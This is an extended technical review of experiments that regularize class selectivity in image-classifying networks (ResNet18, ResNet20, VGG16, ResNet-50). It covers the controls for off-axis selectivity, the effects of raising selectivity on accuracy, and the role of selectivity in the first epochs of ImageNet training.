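Leavitt and Morcos circulated a version in October 2020 that covered ResNet18, ResNet20 and VGG16. They presented the final version as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. It added ResNet50, the d′ experiment and runs that phased in the regularizer over the first five epochs. In those runs, lowering selectivity still improved ResNet18's accuracy and reduced ResNet20's very little.

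No independent group appears to have published a replication as of December 2026. The closest thing to a test on a larger dataset is *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, which shares authors with the original paper. It found that an alpha of −1 in the early and middle layers made little difference on ImageNet.

Leavitt and Morcos caution that their findings are limited to convolutional networks that classify images, and that they may depend on quirks of the benchmark datasets. In an appendix, they say the agreement between VGG16 and ResNet20 suggests that the result probably holds for convolutional networks in general, but two architectures trained on the same ten classes are weak evidence for this.

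Nobody appears to have tried the penalty on a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. The index needs only small changes to work there. *Feature contamination* (2024) measured a variant of it in convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. This variant compares a unit's top class with the average of all classes, including the top one, so the unit with means of 6, 2, 1 and 1 would score 0.41 instead of 0.64. It also takes absolute values in the denominator, because the transformer's activation function, unlike a ReLU, can produce negative numbers. The formula has usable gradients almost everywhere, so it could also serve as a training penalty.

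## Is the selectivity removed, or moved into combinations of units?

The selectivity index is computed for one unit at a time, so a network could lower it by spreading a class preference over several units instead of losing it. Leavitt and Morcos ran two controls to test for this. The results suggest that selectivity did fall in most layers, but that it persisted in combinations of units in the last two convolutional layers. Neither control fully accounts for a simpler way to lower the index, adding a constant to a unit's activations.

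### How a rotation can hide a cat detector

Suppose a layer has one unit that responds only to cats and another that responds equally to everything. If we plot each image as a point, with one unit's activation on each axis, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2.

| Unit | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Trucks | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
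| Cat detector | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unselective unit | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 |
| New unit 1 (sum) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| New unit 2 (difference) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.13 |

The rotation lowers the pair's mean index from 0.5 to 0.19, which would lower the regularization loss. But subtracting new unit 2 from new unit 1 gives means of 4, 0, 0 and 0, a perfect cat detector. The next layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can recover this detector with weights of +1 and −1. This is called off-axis selectivity because the selective direction no longer lies along any single unit's axis.

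If the regularized networks had moved their selectivity into combinations of units, the experiments would still show that a network can classify well without class-selective units, but not that it can do so without class-selective directions.

### Comparing whole layers

The first control uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method for comparing two sets of measurements. Here the measurements are the activations of the same layer in two networks that process the same images. CCA looks for a weighted sum of units in one network and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The distance between the layers is

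distance = 1 − (Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ) / (Σᵢ wᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and wᵢ is its weight.

If one layer is a rotated copy of the other, every correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. The same is true after any other invertible affine change, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching, skewing and adding constants. In the cat example, the CCA distance between the old and new pairs of units would be 0.

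Two networks trained from different random seeds are never exact copies, so the distance between them is always above 0 in practice. As a baseline, Leavitt and Morcos measured the distance between every two of the 20 networks trained with a given negative alpha (190 pairs). They then measured the distance from each of these networks to each of 20 networks trained without the regularizer (400 pairs). If the regularizer only rotates the activations, the two sets of distances should be about the same. If it changes the activations in a way that no affine transformation can undo, the distances to the networks trained without it should be larger.

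They were larger in ResNet20 at every alpha tested (p < 5×10⁻⁶), and in ResNet18 at every alpha except −0.1 (p < 1.3×10⁻⁵). The gap also grew as the penalty became stronger. The exception matters a little because ResNet18's accuracy had already improved at −0.1, where the comparison can't rule out that the selectivity moved into combinations of units.

Leavitt and Morcos used projection-weighted CCA, which complicates the argument slightly. This variant gives a pair of sums more weight if it accounts for more of the original activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) both classify it as sensitive to rotation, unlike plain CCA. Each weight adds up overlaps with individual units, so rotating the units changes the weights. An exact rotation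 still gives a distance of 0, because an average of ones is 1 whatever the weights. But when networks match imperfectly, a rotation alone can change the distance somewhat.

The weighting also makes the comparison less sensitive to directions that are active for only one class, which are the ones of most interest here. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to agreement along directions with high variance. In a dataset of 200 classes, a direction active for only one class has about a fiftieth of the variance of an equally strong direction active for half of them. Whether a network loses or keeps many single-class directions could therefore make little difference to the distance.

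A more basic problem is that a representation can change without becoming less selective. The distance would also grow if the regularized networks learned different textures or shapes, or kept their class-selective directions and changed everything else. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks can behave alike but have dissimilar representations. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether such distances track differences in what networks do, for example after important directions are removed, and found that CCA often did poorly. So the CCA results are good evidence that the regularizer does more than rotate activations, but they are little help in judging how much selectivity is left.

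### Searching for the most selective rotation

The other control measures selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the rotation of the activations that gives the highest average selectivity index:

1. They recorded every unit's activation for every validation image, in a matrix A with one row per image and one column per unit.
2. They multiplied A by a square matrix W, so that each column of the result is a weighted sum of the original units.
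3. They subtracted each column's minimum, because the index needs numbers that are zero or above.
4. They adjusted W by gradient descent to maximize the average index of the columns, for up to 3,500 steps.
5. They applied the finished W to the test images, shifted the columns again and calculated the index.

W had to be orthonormal, meaning the new axes are at right angles and keep the original scale. Otherwise, the best solution would point every axis in the single most selective direction. Using test images guards against a W that only fits chance patterns in the validation images. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the search for each layer of each network at each alpha.

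For the pair of rotated units above, the search should find the hidden cat detector. If the regularizer had only rotated the activations, the best rotation would be about as selective in regularized networks as in ordinary ones. Instead, it became less selective as the penalty increased, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. This is better evidence of lost selectivity than the CCA distances, because it measures selectivity directly.

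The best rotation was always more selective than the units. Leavitt and Morcos expected this, since the search picks the most selective axes. It still means the single-unit figures understate how much selectivity a later layer can use.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best rotation was nearly the same at every alpha. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output may protect these layers. In the final layer, some combinations of units must be selective, because the network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of that layer's units, and an accurate network has to score cats higher than other images. So where the penalty made single units in these layers less selective, the selectivity seems to have moved into combinations of units.

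Leavitt and Morcos overstate their result when they call the selectivity of the best rotation they found an upper bound and conclude that the regularizer lowers selectivity "across all basis sets". Gradient descent can stop short of the best solution, so the true maximum may be higher. The search also covers only axes at right angles to each other, but the directions that best pick out cats and dogs might be less than 90 degrees apart. And it maximizes an average over all the axes, so a few highly selective directions could remain among many unselective ones without raising the result much.

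### Adding a constant

Adding a positive constant to a unit's activations lowers its selectivity index without rotating the representation or losing information. For example, if a unit's mean activations for two classes are 3 and 1, adding 8 to every activation lowers its index from 0.5 to 0.1, and the next layer can cancel the constant.

Leavitt and Morcos don't work through this case, and the analysis below is not a published result. It starts with the outcome each control would have if the regularizer had only added constants.

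CCA works with correlations, and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. If the regularizer had only added constants, the distances to ordinary networks would have matched the baseline. They were larger, so the regularizer must have done something else as well, except perhaps in ResNet18 at an alpha of −0.1. But we can't tell from the distances how much of the fall in the index came from constants. In principle, constants could account for nearly all of the fall, and some unrelated change could have produced the extra distance.

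The search for the best rotation looks more useful here because it subtracts each column's minimum. If the lowest activation of the example unit was originally 0, it is 8 after the shift. Subtracting 8 brings the means back to 3 and 1 and the index back to 0.5. Adding constants alone would therefore not change the selectivity of the best rotation, but that selectivity fell.

This reasoning depends on the network adding the constant after the ReLU. In these networks, the easiest place to add one is before the ReLU, because batch normalization gives each unit a trainable shift there. That shift changes which values the ReLU sets to zero.

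For example, suppose the input to a unit's ReLU follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for cats and on 0 for all other classes. For simplicity, the unit outputs a single number, not a feature map. After the ReLU, the mean activation is 1.08 for cats and 0.40 for the rest, so the index is 0.46. If the shift rises by 4, the ReLU cuts off almost nothing, the means become 5 and 4, and the index falls to 0.11. The lowest of 10,000 activations would be only about 0.15, so subtracting it would leave the index at 0.11.

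The unit has lost no information about class. If anything, it has gained some, because it now also passes on the values that the ReLU used to set to zero. But both controls would still show a change. The search would show less selectivity, at least along this unit's axis, and CCA would show a difference because the old and new activations have a correlation of only about 0.86.

A network can't shift all its units this way and still work well. A ReLU that never cuts anything off has no effect, and without working ReLUs a stack of layers can do no more than a single layer. So the networks that kept their accuracy must have left many units with working ReLUs. Under very strong penalties, larger shifts may be part of why accuracy falls. Comparing the trained shifts in regularized and ordinary networks would show how common this was, but Leavitt and Morcos don't report the shifts.

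### Checking with precision

Leavitt and Morcos also measured each unit's precision, the share of its most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. They used the top 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and the top 50 for Tiny ImageNet, matching the number of test images per class. If cats are the most common class in a unit's top 50 images, with 20 images, its precision is 0.4. A unit that ignored class would score a little over 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet.

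Precision fell in both ResNets when alpha was negative. When alpha was positive, precision rose consistently in ResNet18, but only at the smaller values in ResNet20. At larger values, precision and the selectivity index no longer moved together reliably, probably because a unit can reach a high index by responding to very few images. A unit that responds only to ten cat pictures has an index of 1, but its precision on CIFAR-10 is about 0.11.

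Constants added after the ReLU can't explain the fall in precision, because they leave the images in the same order. A shift before the ReLU can change the order, because a convolutional unit's activation is an average over positions. Suppose the inputs to the ReLU at two positions are 4 and −4 for one image, and 1 and 1 for another. The averages after the ReLU are 2 and 1. Adding 4 to every input changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the order. Such shifts could therefore account for some of the fall in precision. If they do, the unit's average activation is a worse guide to class, although the full feature map might still contain the class information.

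Precision can't detect off-axis selectivity either, because it also measures one unit at a time. In the first example, new unit 2 responds least to cats and equally to everything else, so its top images would be a mixture of dogs, cars and trucks. The search for the best rotation does cover combinations of units, but it is more sensitive than precision to shifts before the ReLU. A network that combined rotations with shifts could therefore lower both measures while keeping more of its selectivity than either measure shows.

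Such a combination seems less likely than a real loss of selectivity in the layers before the last two, but these experiments don't rule it out. The search for the best rotation could be repeated with d′ in place of the selectivity index to test this. Adding a constant doesn't change d′, and a shift before the ReLU would affect d′ much less than it affects the index. If the best d′ also fell as the penalty became stronger, shifts would be a much less plausible explanation.

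## What happens to accuracy when selectivity is raised?

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. At an alpha of 5, ResNet18 lost about half of its accuracy and ResNet20 about two thirds. Leavitt and Morcos had expected accuracy to improve or stay the same. They suspected that selectivity might be enough for good performance, even if it wasn't necessary, because class-selective units are so common in brains and artificial networks.

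### How far accuracy falls

ResNet18 and VGG16 lost significant accuracy at an alpha of 0.1, the smallest value tested. Leavitt and Morcos report in the first version of their paper that ResNet20's loss became significant only at 0.2. Its accuracy then fell faster than ResNet18's, however.

| Network | Accuracy from guessing | Ordinary training | Alpha of 2 | Alpha of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 51.6% | about 46–47% | about 25% |
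| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | about 91% | about 60% | about 30% |

At an alpha of 5, ResNet18 was still 50 times better than chance and ResNet20 only three times better, although the two accuracy figures look similar. ResNet50 also lost accuracy, though its tests stopped at an alpha of 1.

The ResNet18 figure for an alpha of 2 is an estimate. Leavitt and Morcos report that accuracy was 6 points higher at an alpha of −2 than at +2, and that at −2 it was between the ordinary 51.6% and the peak of 53.6%. At most 2 of those 6 points are therefore a gain from lowering selectivity, and the rest are a loss from raising it.

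Comparing equal values of alpha exaggerates the contrast, because selectivity has more room to rise than to fall. ResNet20 starts with a selectivity of 0.22, so with an alpha of −2 it can reduce its loss by at most 0.44, by removing all selectivity, compared with at most 1.56 with an alpha of +2.

At large positive alphas, the reward for selectivity can outweigh classification. Suppose alpha is 5 on CIFAR-10. A network that guesses at random, but whose units all have an index of 1, has a loss of 2.3 − 5 = −2.7. A network that classifies every image correctly with ResNet20's usual selectivity has a higher loss, 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. The guessing network starts to have the lower loss at an alpha of about 3 for ResNet20 and about 8 for ResNet18, which may be part of the reason ResNet20 collapsed sooner. The largest drops in accuracy are therefore weak evidence about networks that are still training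 mainly to classify. The drops at small alphas, which are much smaller, are better evidence.

### Raising selectivity in only some layers

Leavitt and Morcos also raised selectivity in only the first three layers or only the last three. They thought the last three might benefit, since the output layer that follows has to be class-selective anyway. Instead, accuracy dropped immediately in both ResNet18 and ResNet20.

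The regularizer reduced accuracy most when applied to the late layers. In the published plots, which go up to an alpha of 5, regularizing the first three layers never takes ResNet18 much below 48% or ResNet20 much below 86%. Regularizing the last three takes them down to roughly 10% and 20%. One possible reason is that later layers can compensate for changes in the first three, while only the output layer follows the last three.

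### Dead and silent units

The first version of the paper raises the possibility that the optimization process, rather than selectivity itself, lowered accuracy. At large alphas, ResNet20's selectivity no longer rose steadily with alpha, and many of its units were dead. The number of dead units grew roughly in proportion to alpha.

A dead unit has a selectivity index of 0, so killing units doesn't improve the regularization term. Their deaths are probably a side effect. A positive alpha pushes down a unit's response to every class but one, and a step that is too large can push the response below zero for all images. The ReLU then has an output and a slope of zero for every image, so training can no longer adjust the unit's weights. A network with many dead units is effectively smaller, which could explain its lower accuracy.

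To test this, Leavitt and Morcos retrained ResNet20 with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. They tried five slopes from 0.0001 to 0.5. Dead units disappeared at every slope, but accuracy still collapsed as alpha increased. Only the largest slope reduced the drop in accuracy, and the effect was small.

The smallest slopes are a weak test, because a unit that passes on only a ten-thousandth of its negative input is effectively dead. A slope of 0.5 is a much better test. The most convincing evidence comes from ResNet18, whose accuracy had already halved by an alpha of 5, although it had almost no dead units below an alpha of 30 and at most 3% above that.

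Another possibility is that units reached a high index by being inactive for nearly all images and responding weakly to a few. Leavitt and Morcos checked how many images produced any activation in each unit. At an alpha of 0.7, most units in both networks still responded to at least 80% of images, although ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy. In ResNet18, the share of units that were inactive for at least half of the images exceeded a tenth only at alphas of 10 and above.

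This check rules out silent units but not nearly silent ones, since any activation above zero counts as a response. For example, a unit could output 10 for one picture of a cat and 0.01 for every other image in the Tiny ImageNet test set. With 50 images per class, its mean activation would be about 0.21 for cats and 0.01 for the other classes, which gives an index of 0.91. It would pass the check because it responds to every image, yet it would be useless for recognizing cats. More generally, units that respond rarely but very strongly tend to score high when there are few images per class, whatever those images show.

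Such units can't fully explain the ResNet18 results, because its precision kept rising with alpha. They may explain more of the ResNet20 results, where precision rose only at the smaller alphas.

Leavitt and Morcos also considered whether the regularizer locks each unit into the class it prefers at the start of training. At every alpha, nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once during training. ResNet18's units changed less often at alphas of 0.3 and above, but not at 0.1 or 0.2, even though accuracy was already lower at those values. ResNet20 showed no clear pattern.

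### Why one class per unit could be wasteful

With those explanations largely excluded, a plausible remaining one is that very selective units make poor use of a network's capacity, though the experiments did not measure this.

ResNet18's first layer has 64 units, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If each unit responded to only one class, at least 136 classes would activate no unit in that layer, so the rest of the network could not tell them apart. If the network recognized the other 64 classes perfectly and guessed the same one of the 136 for everything else, it would reach the highest possible accuracy, 65 out of 200, or 32.5%.

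Classes also share features. If a positive alpha turns an animal detector into a cat detector, the network needs a separate unit for dogs, and each unit learns mainly from its own class. In Tiny ImageNet, a unit that responded to only one class would learn from about 450 training images, while an edge detector can learn from all 90,000.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use a similar idea to explain which units become selective without any regularizer. In their mathematical model, a network has more features to represent than neurons, so only the most important features get a neuron mostly to themselves, and the others share. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion, they looked for neurons whose activation patterns matched across independently trained models. Larger models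 had more of these matching neurons, and the matching neurons were more selective, but they made up a smaller fraction of the total. The other neurons remained less selective. If this account is right, a regularizer that pushes every unit towards one class works against how networks normally divide their capacity. But the evidence is correlational and concerns selectivity for features in general, not class labels.

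The experiments on separate layers fit the argument less well. In the plots for ResNet18, the first three layers reached a mean index of about 0.9, yet accuracy stayed around 48% or higher, above the 32.5% limit. That limit applies only when the index is exactly 1. At 0.90, each unit can still respond equally to a dozen classes, so with 64 units, each class can have almost four units responding to it on average.

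A shortage of units can't explain why the damage was greatest in the late layers. ResNet18's last layers have 512 units each for 200 classes, and ResNet20's have 64 for ten. The cause might instead be that the index doesn't require different units to prefer different classes, so many units could prefer the same few and still score highly. Random overlap would be too small to account for the collapse, since assigning preferred classes at random to ResNet18's 512 units would leave only about 15 of the 200 classes without a unit. Leavitt and Morcos counted how often units changed their preferred class, but not how many classes the units covered between them.

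Comparing networks of different widths would test the capacity explanation more directly. If that explanation is right, a network with twice as many units per layer should lose less accuracy at the same selectivity.

### Is selectivity "not sufficient"?

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is not sufficient for good performance. Synced's *Facebook AI Says Class Selectivity In Neurons May Impair DNN Performance* (2020), a news report on the research, restates this as selectivity not guaranteeing that a network will function properly. The claim is true in that sense, but it hardly needed an experiment, since a network whose units all responded only to cats would have a mean class selectivity of 1 and could not tell a dog from a truck.

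In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos use "sufficiency" differently, to mean that the presence of selectivity is beneficial. The experiments test that claim only in part. They show that using this regularizer to push all units, or all units in a group of layers, above their usual selectivity makes accuracy worse. Extra selectivity might still help in a few well-chosen units, or with a regularizer that also made the units cover all the classes.

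Leavitt and Morcos also describe trained networks as "perched precariously at a performance cliff", meaning that their ordinary selectivity is close to the most they can have before accuracy drops. ResNet20 fits this description best. Its accuracy hardly changes as selectivity rises from about 0.09 to its usual 0.22, then falls at higher selectivity.

ResNet18's accuracy falls gradually as selectivity rises. It peaked at a selectivity of 0.22 and was already two points lower at the usual 0.35, so a further loss at higher selectivity continues the same trend. VGG16 shows the least evidence of a sharp drop. In its plot, an alpha of 1 raises mean selectivity from 0.35 to about 0.8, which means a typical unit goes from responding twice as strongly to its top class as to other classes to responding nine times as strongly. Accuracy is still about 85%, about six points below normal, which is a small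 loss for such a large change in selectivity. With 20 copies of each network, even a fraction of a point can be statistically significant, so a "significant" loss may still be small.

### Selectivity or the way of producing it?

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* recommends that researchers establish whether a result comes from the system they study or from their method. This remains unsettled for positive alphas. High selectivity may itself lower accuracy, or accuracy may fall because training optimizes this particular index.

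Raising d′, a measure of selectivity that takes the spread of a unit's responses into account, also reduced accuracy rapidly in both ResNets. This is evidence that the drop in accuracy isn't due to a quirk of the index. The d′ regularizer would give little reward to the imaginary unit that responds strongly to one cat picture, because that unit's responses to cats vary so much. But it still rewards units for separating one class from all the others, and it still competes with the cross-entropy. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the harm comes from selectivity itself or from forcing a network to become selective.

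Some evidence suggests that part of the accuracy loss comes from imposing the regularizer abruptly. When Leavitt and Morcos phased it in over the first five epochs, raising selectivity did less damage. They call the difference slight and attribute it to the regularizer otherwise pushing networks into poor solutions early in training, a period that *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* studies separately. In ResNet18, the difference may be larger than they suggest. The plot with the phase-in goes up to an alpha of 5, but its accuracy axis goes down only to about 42%, compared with an accuracy of about 25% without the phase-in. Unless the plot leaves out the lowest results, the phase-in prevented most of the loss.

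Specialized units can also emerge without any pressure to specialize. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) examined fully connected networks with 4,096 neurons, trained on inputs that fall into clusters. A substantial fraction of the active neurons specialized in one cluster, and many of those responded mainly to inputs from it. In two experiments, keeping only the active neurons and refitting the output largely preserved performance. These networks are very different from image classifiers, but the results suggest that specialized neurons and good performance can coexist when training produces both.

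An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training networks to the same selectivity in different ways. The loss would penalize distance from a target selectivity, such as 0.6, rather than reward as much selectivity as possible. Some networks would have this penalty from the start, and others would have it introduced gradually after ordinary training. The penalty would use the selectivity index in some networks and d′ in others, with the d′ target chosen to give the same final index. The experimenter would tune the learning rate for each version, and could also include networks built with class-specific filters.

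If all the networks lost about the same amount of accuracy at a selectivity of 0.6, selectivity itself would be the likely cause. If some kept their usual accuracy at that level, the losses in the original experiments would have come from how the regularizer raised selectivity rather than from high selectivity itself.

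## When in training does selectivity matter?

A strong penalty on selectivity lowered the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet only if it was active from the start of training. When the penalty began one to five epochs later, accuracy hardly changed. This is the main finding of *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, a 2023 study by Omkar Ranadive and four colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos. They wanted to know why networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it.

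### An early peak

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The network has an initial convolutional stage followed by four modules, numbered 4 to 7. Each module is a stack of blocks, with a shortcut connection around each block. After every epoch, they used 50,000 validation images to measure the selectivity of the units at each block's output.

Selectivity jumped in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6, it then fell quickly over three to five epochs before slowly levelling off. In module 7, closest to the output, it stayed high. In a run that saved the network ten times per epoch, the jump came within the first 2,000 batches of 128 images, or about a fifth of the first epoch.

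Mean selectivity settled at about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. A typical unit in module 7 responds almost six times as strongly to its top class as to the others, while a typical unit in modules 4 or 5 responds less than twice as strongly. Some of the selectivity in modules 4 and 5 is probably noise. With 1,000 classes and 50 validation images per class, a completely unselective unit would have a measured selectivity of about 0.1, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for small batches.

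ResNet18 and ResNet34 settled at about the same values, but the early jump appeared only in modules 6 and 7. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that these networks may show less of a jump because they have fewer layers and far fewer units per layer.

They call the selectivity that remains in early and middle layers a "vestige" of the peak. If so, most units that are selective at the end of training should have become selective in the first epoch. The published curves average over units, so they can't confirm this.

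### Ablation at different epochs

Ranadive and colleagues ablated units in networks saved at different epochs to find out when the networks rely on their selective units. They removed more and more units from one module, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They rescaled accuracy to run from 0 to 100 at each epoch, because networks are much less accurate early in training than at the end. The area under the resulting curve is small if accuracy drops after only a few removals.

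In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective units first did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. The effect was strongest in module 6 and unclear in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage at every epoch, so the trend isn't just a result of networks being more fragile early in training.

But in all three modules, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch. The abstract describes class-selective neurons as "important for network function" early in training, but in these modules that is true only relative to their importance later. In module 7, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

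### Changing when the regularizer starts

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether a network has to become selective to train well by applying the selectivity regularizer during different periods of training. They penalized selectivity only in modules 4 to 6, because they already expected module 7 to need selectivity, and ran most of these experiments for 20 epochs.

| Alpha | Modules | When the regularizer was on | Accuracy |
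|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4–6 | from the start, or from epoch 5 | little different from ordinary training |
| −5 | 4–6 | from the start | worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| −10 or −20 | 4–6 | from the start | much worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| −20 | 4–6 | from epoch 5 | almost as good as ordinary training |
| −20 | 4–6 | first four epochs only | recovered by about epoch 20 |
| +10 or +20 | 4–6 | first four epochs only | much worse than ordinary training |
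| +1 or +5 | 4–7 | first four epochs, or only the first | worse than ordinary training |

The main comparison used an alpha of −20 and five copies of each network. Starting the penalty from the random initial weights prevented the early peak and lowered accuracy on both the training and validation images, so the network was failing to learn its training data rather than overfitting. Starting after one to five epochs gave results similar to ordinary training, so the damage depends on the first epoch. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty began at the start of training than at epoch 5.

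Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the early rise in selectivity is essential to successful training. Another explanation is that a penalty this strong prevents a new network from learning much. Even a completely unselective unit would score about 0.4 by the earlier estimate for batches of 256 images. At an alpha of −20, that adds about 8 to the loss, which is more than the cross-entropy of 6.9 for a network that guesses among 1,000 classes. The optimizer can reduce the penalty by making each unit respond alike to all images, but a classifier has to learn to tell them apart.

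The results for the smaller networks fit this second explanation better. Their early modules had no peak to suppress, yet the penalty still did harm, although that harm could also have come from suppressing the peak in module 6. The control with random class labels, suggested earlier for the accuracy gain, would help here too. If it did as much damage from the start of training as the real penalty, class selectivity would probably not be the cause.

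Raising selectivity early didn't help either. At alphas of +10 and +20, the selectivity index in modules 4 to 6 rose close to 1, higher than in module 7, which was not regularized. Ranadive and colleagues then tried smaller values and included module 7, but accuracy still fell. They infer that an ordinary network learns roughly the "right" amount of selectivity. The evidence is weak, because an alpha of −1 made little difference. Several large increases and decreases in selectivity were harmful, and even an alpha of +1 was harmful.

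They also looked at which classes the networks predicted. With 50,000 validation images, even predictions would give 50 per class. They averaged the counts of the five most frequently predicted classes and found that regularizing in either direction raised this average during the first few epochs. They suggest that changing selectivity disturbs learning by making the network favour a few classes. Poor learning could also be the cause of the uneven predictions, since a network that has learned little often predicts the same few classes for most images.

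### Is the first epoch a critical period?

Ranadive and colleagues describe the start of training as a "critical period". Neuroscientists use the term for a stage of development in which an animal needs certain experiences, such as normal vision, and may never fully recover if it misses them. Machine-learning researchers often use it more loosely. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) define the end of a critical period as the epoch after which additions to training, such as data augmentation, bring little or no further benefit.

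The ImageNet results don't support a critical period in the stricter sense. When Ranadive and colleagues applied an alpha of −20 for the first four epochs and then switched it off, the network reached normal accuracy for that stage of training by about epoch 20, even though it had missed the supposedly essential epoch.

In a 60-epoch comparison at an alpha of −20, with the penalty left on, the network penalized from the start never recovered, while the one penalized from epoch 5 did well. Both trained on the same loss for the last 55 epochs, so the early epochs do have a lasting effect, but only while the penalty continues. This may be because a network that has already learned useful features can keep them under the penalty, whereas a new network can't develop them.

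Selectivity might still be necessary at an early stage of learning, whenever that stage happens. If so, the network penalized for four epochs should have had its own peak in selectivity soon after the penalty ended. Checking this would require a plot of that network's selectivity during training, but the study reports only its accuracy.

Even the best-known critical period in neural networks may be less permanent than it first seemed. Achille and colleagues originally found that networks first trained on blurred images stayed less accurate even after long training on sharp ones. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The learning rate started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of degraded images it had fallen to about 0.005. Resetting it to 0.1 when training switched to clean images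 almost eliminated the loss in accuracy.

This suggests some of the damage was permanent only because later training steps were too small to undo it. In the ImageNet experiment, the learning rate was probably still at its initial 0.1 when the penalty ended after four epochs, since standard ImageNet training keeps it there for about 30. A harder test would keep the penalty on for 40 epochs or more, then remove it, resetting the learning rate in some runs but not in others.

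### Why would early layers become selective so quickly?

Ranadive and colleagues propose that a network is close to linear at the start of training, so its stacked layers can do little more than a single layer could. If so, its early and late layers have similar information to work with, and training may push all of them to separate the classes at once. The shortcut connections could then carry class-selective signals from early layers straight to the output, giving the network a crude solution that it later replaces with a better one.

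Their evidence comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two layers' representations are. In its simplest form, for the same set of images, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per image, one column per unit, and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is close to 1 when images with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other, and close to 0 when the similarities in the two layers are unrelated. Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change CKA.

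In six networks, module 4's CKA with module 7 and with the output layer was high for the first few epochs, then fell to a low level. The other pairs of modules followed a similar pattern. Later in training, module 4 was most similar to module 5, then module 6, then module 7, as expected if each module transforms the representation further.

The timing fits the proposal, but high similarity between layers doesn't show that the network is linear. A linear layer would lower CKA if it stretched some directions and shrank others, while a nonlinear layer could leave CKA high. This is especially likely in a ResNet, where each block adds its result to its input. If the added part is small, the output resembles the input whatever the block computes. A more direct test would be to fit the best linear function from pixels to the network's outputs at each stage of training and measure how much it leaves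 unexplained.

The results for ResNet18 and ResNet34 are also hard to reconcile with this idea. Both networks have shortcuts too, so a near-linear start should also make their early modules selective, but modules 4 and 5 showed no jump in selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues present the idea as speculation and say it is still unknown how early selectivity helps training.

More recent theory supports one part of the account, that networks begin with simple solutions. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) analyses a "student" network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, and single student neurons come to match single teacher neurons only afterwards. In this theory, then, neurons specialize after the simple phase, while on ImageNet class selectivity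 peaks during it. The two results don't conflict, because matching a teacher neuron and preferring a class are different properties, but the theory doesn't explain the peak.

### Comparison with the earlier accuracy gains

ResNet18 became two points more accurate on Tiny ImageNet with a selectivity penalty that was on from the first training step, which seems to conflict with the finding that early selectivity is essential. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the strength of the penalty. ResNet18 gained accuracy at alphas between −0.1 and −2.5 and lost it beyond −3.5. On ImageNet, an alpha of −1 made little difference, and the reported harm began at −5. Both studies found that a mild penalty from the start is harmless or helpful, but a strong one reduces accuracy.

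There was no gain on ImageNet, possibly because ImageNet has more than twice as many training images per class, which leaves less room for a regularizer to help. The comparison at an alpha of −1 also stopped at epoch 20 of a normal 90, which may be too early to see a regularizer's benefit to final accuracy.

The ImageNet study adds that an alpha of −20 does almost no harm if it starts late. Ranadive and colleagues contrast this with the large losses that Leavitt and Morcos found at much weaker settings, but the two regularizers covered different layers. Leavitt and Morcos penalized every convolutional layer. The ImageNet version left out module 7 and, in the other modules, penalized only the output of each three-layer block. It therefore acted directly on the outputs of only 13 of the network's 49 main convolutional layers, and the rest could stay as selective as before. The comparison between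 starting at epoch 0 and at epoch 5 avoids this problem because both used the same layers.

The two studies' epochs also differ greatly in length. The Tiny ImageNet experiment used 90,000 training images in batches of 4,096, so an epoch was only 22 training steps and all 90 epochs came to about 1,980. One epoch of ImageNet at a batch size of 256 is about 5,000 steps. ResNet18's entire training on Tiny ImageNet therefore took fewer steps than the first ImageNet epoch, though it processed as many images as about six ImageNet epochs.

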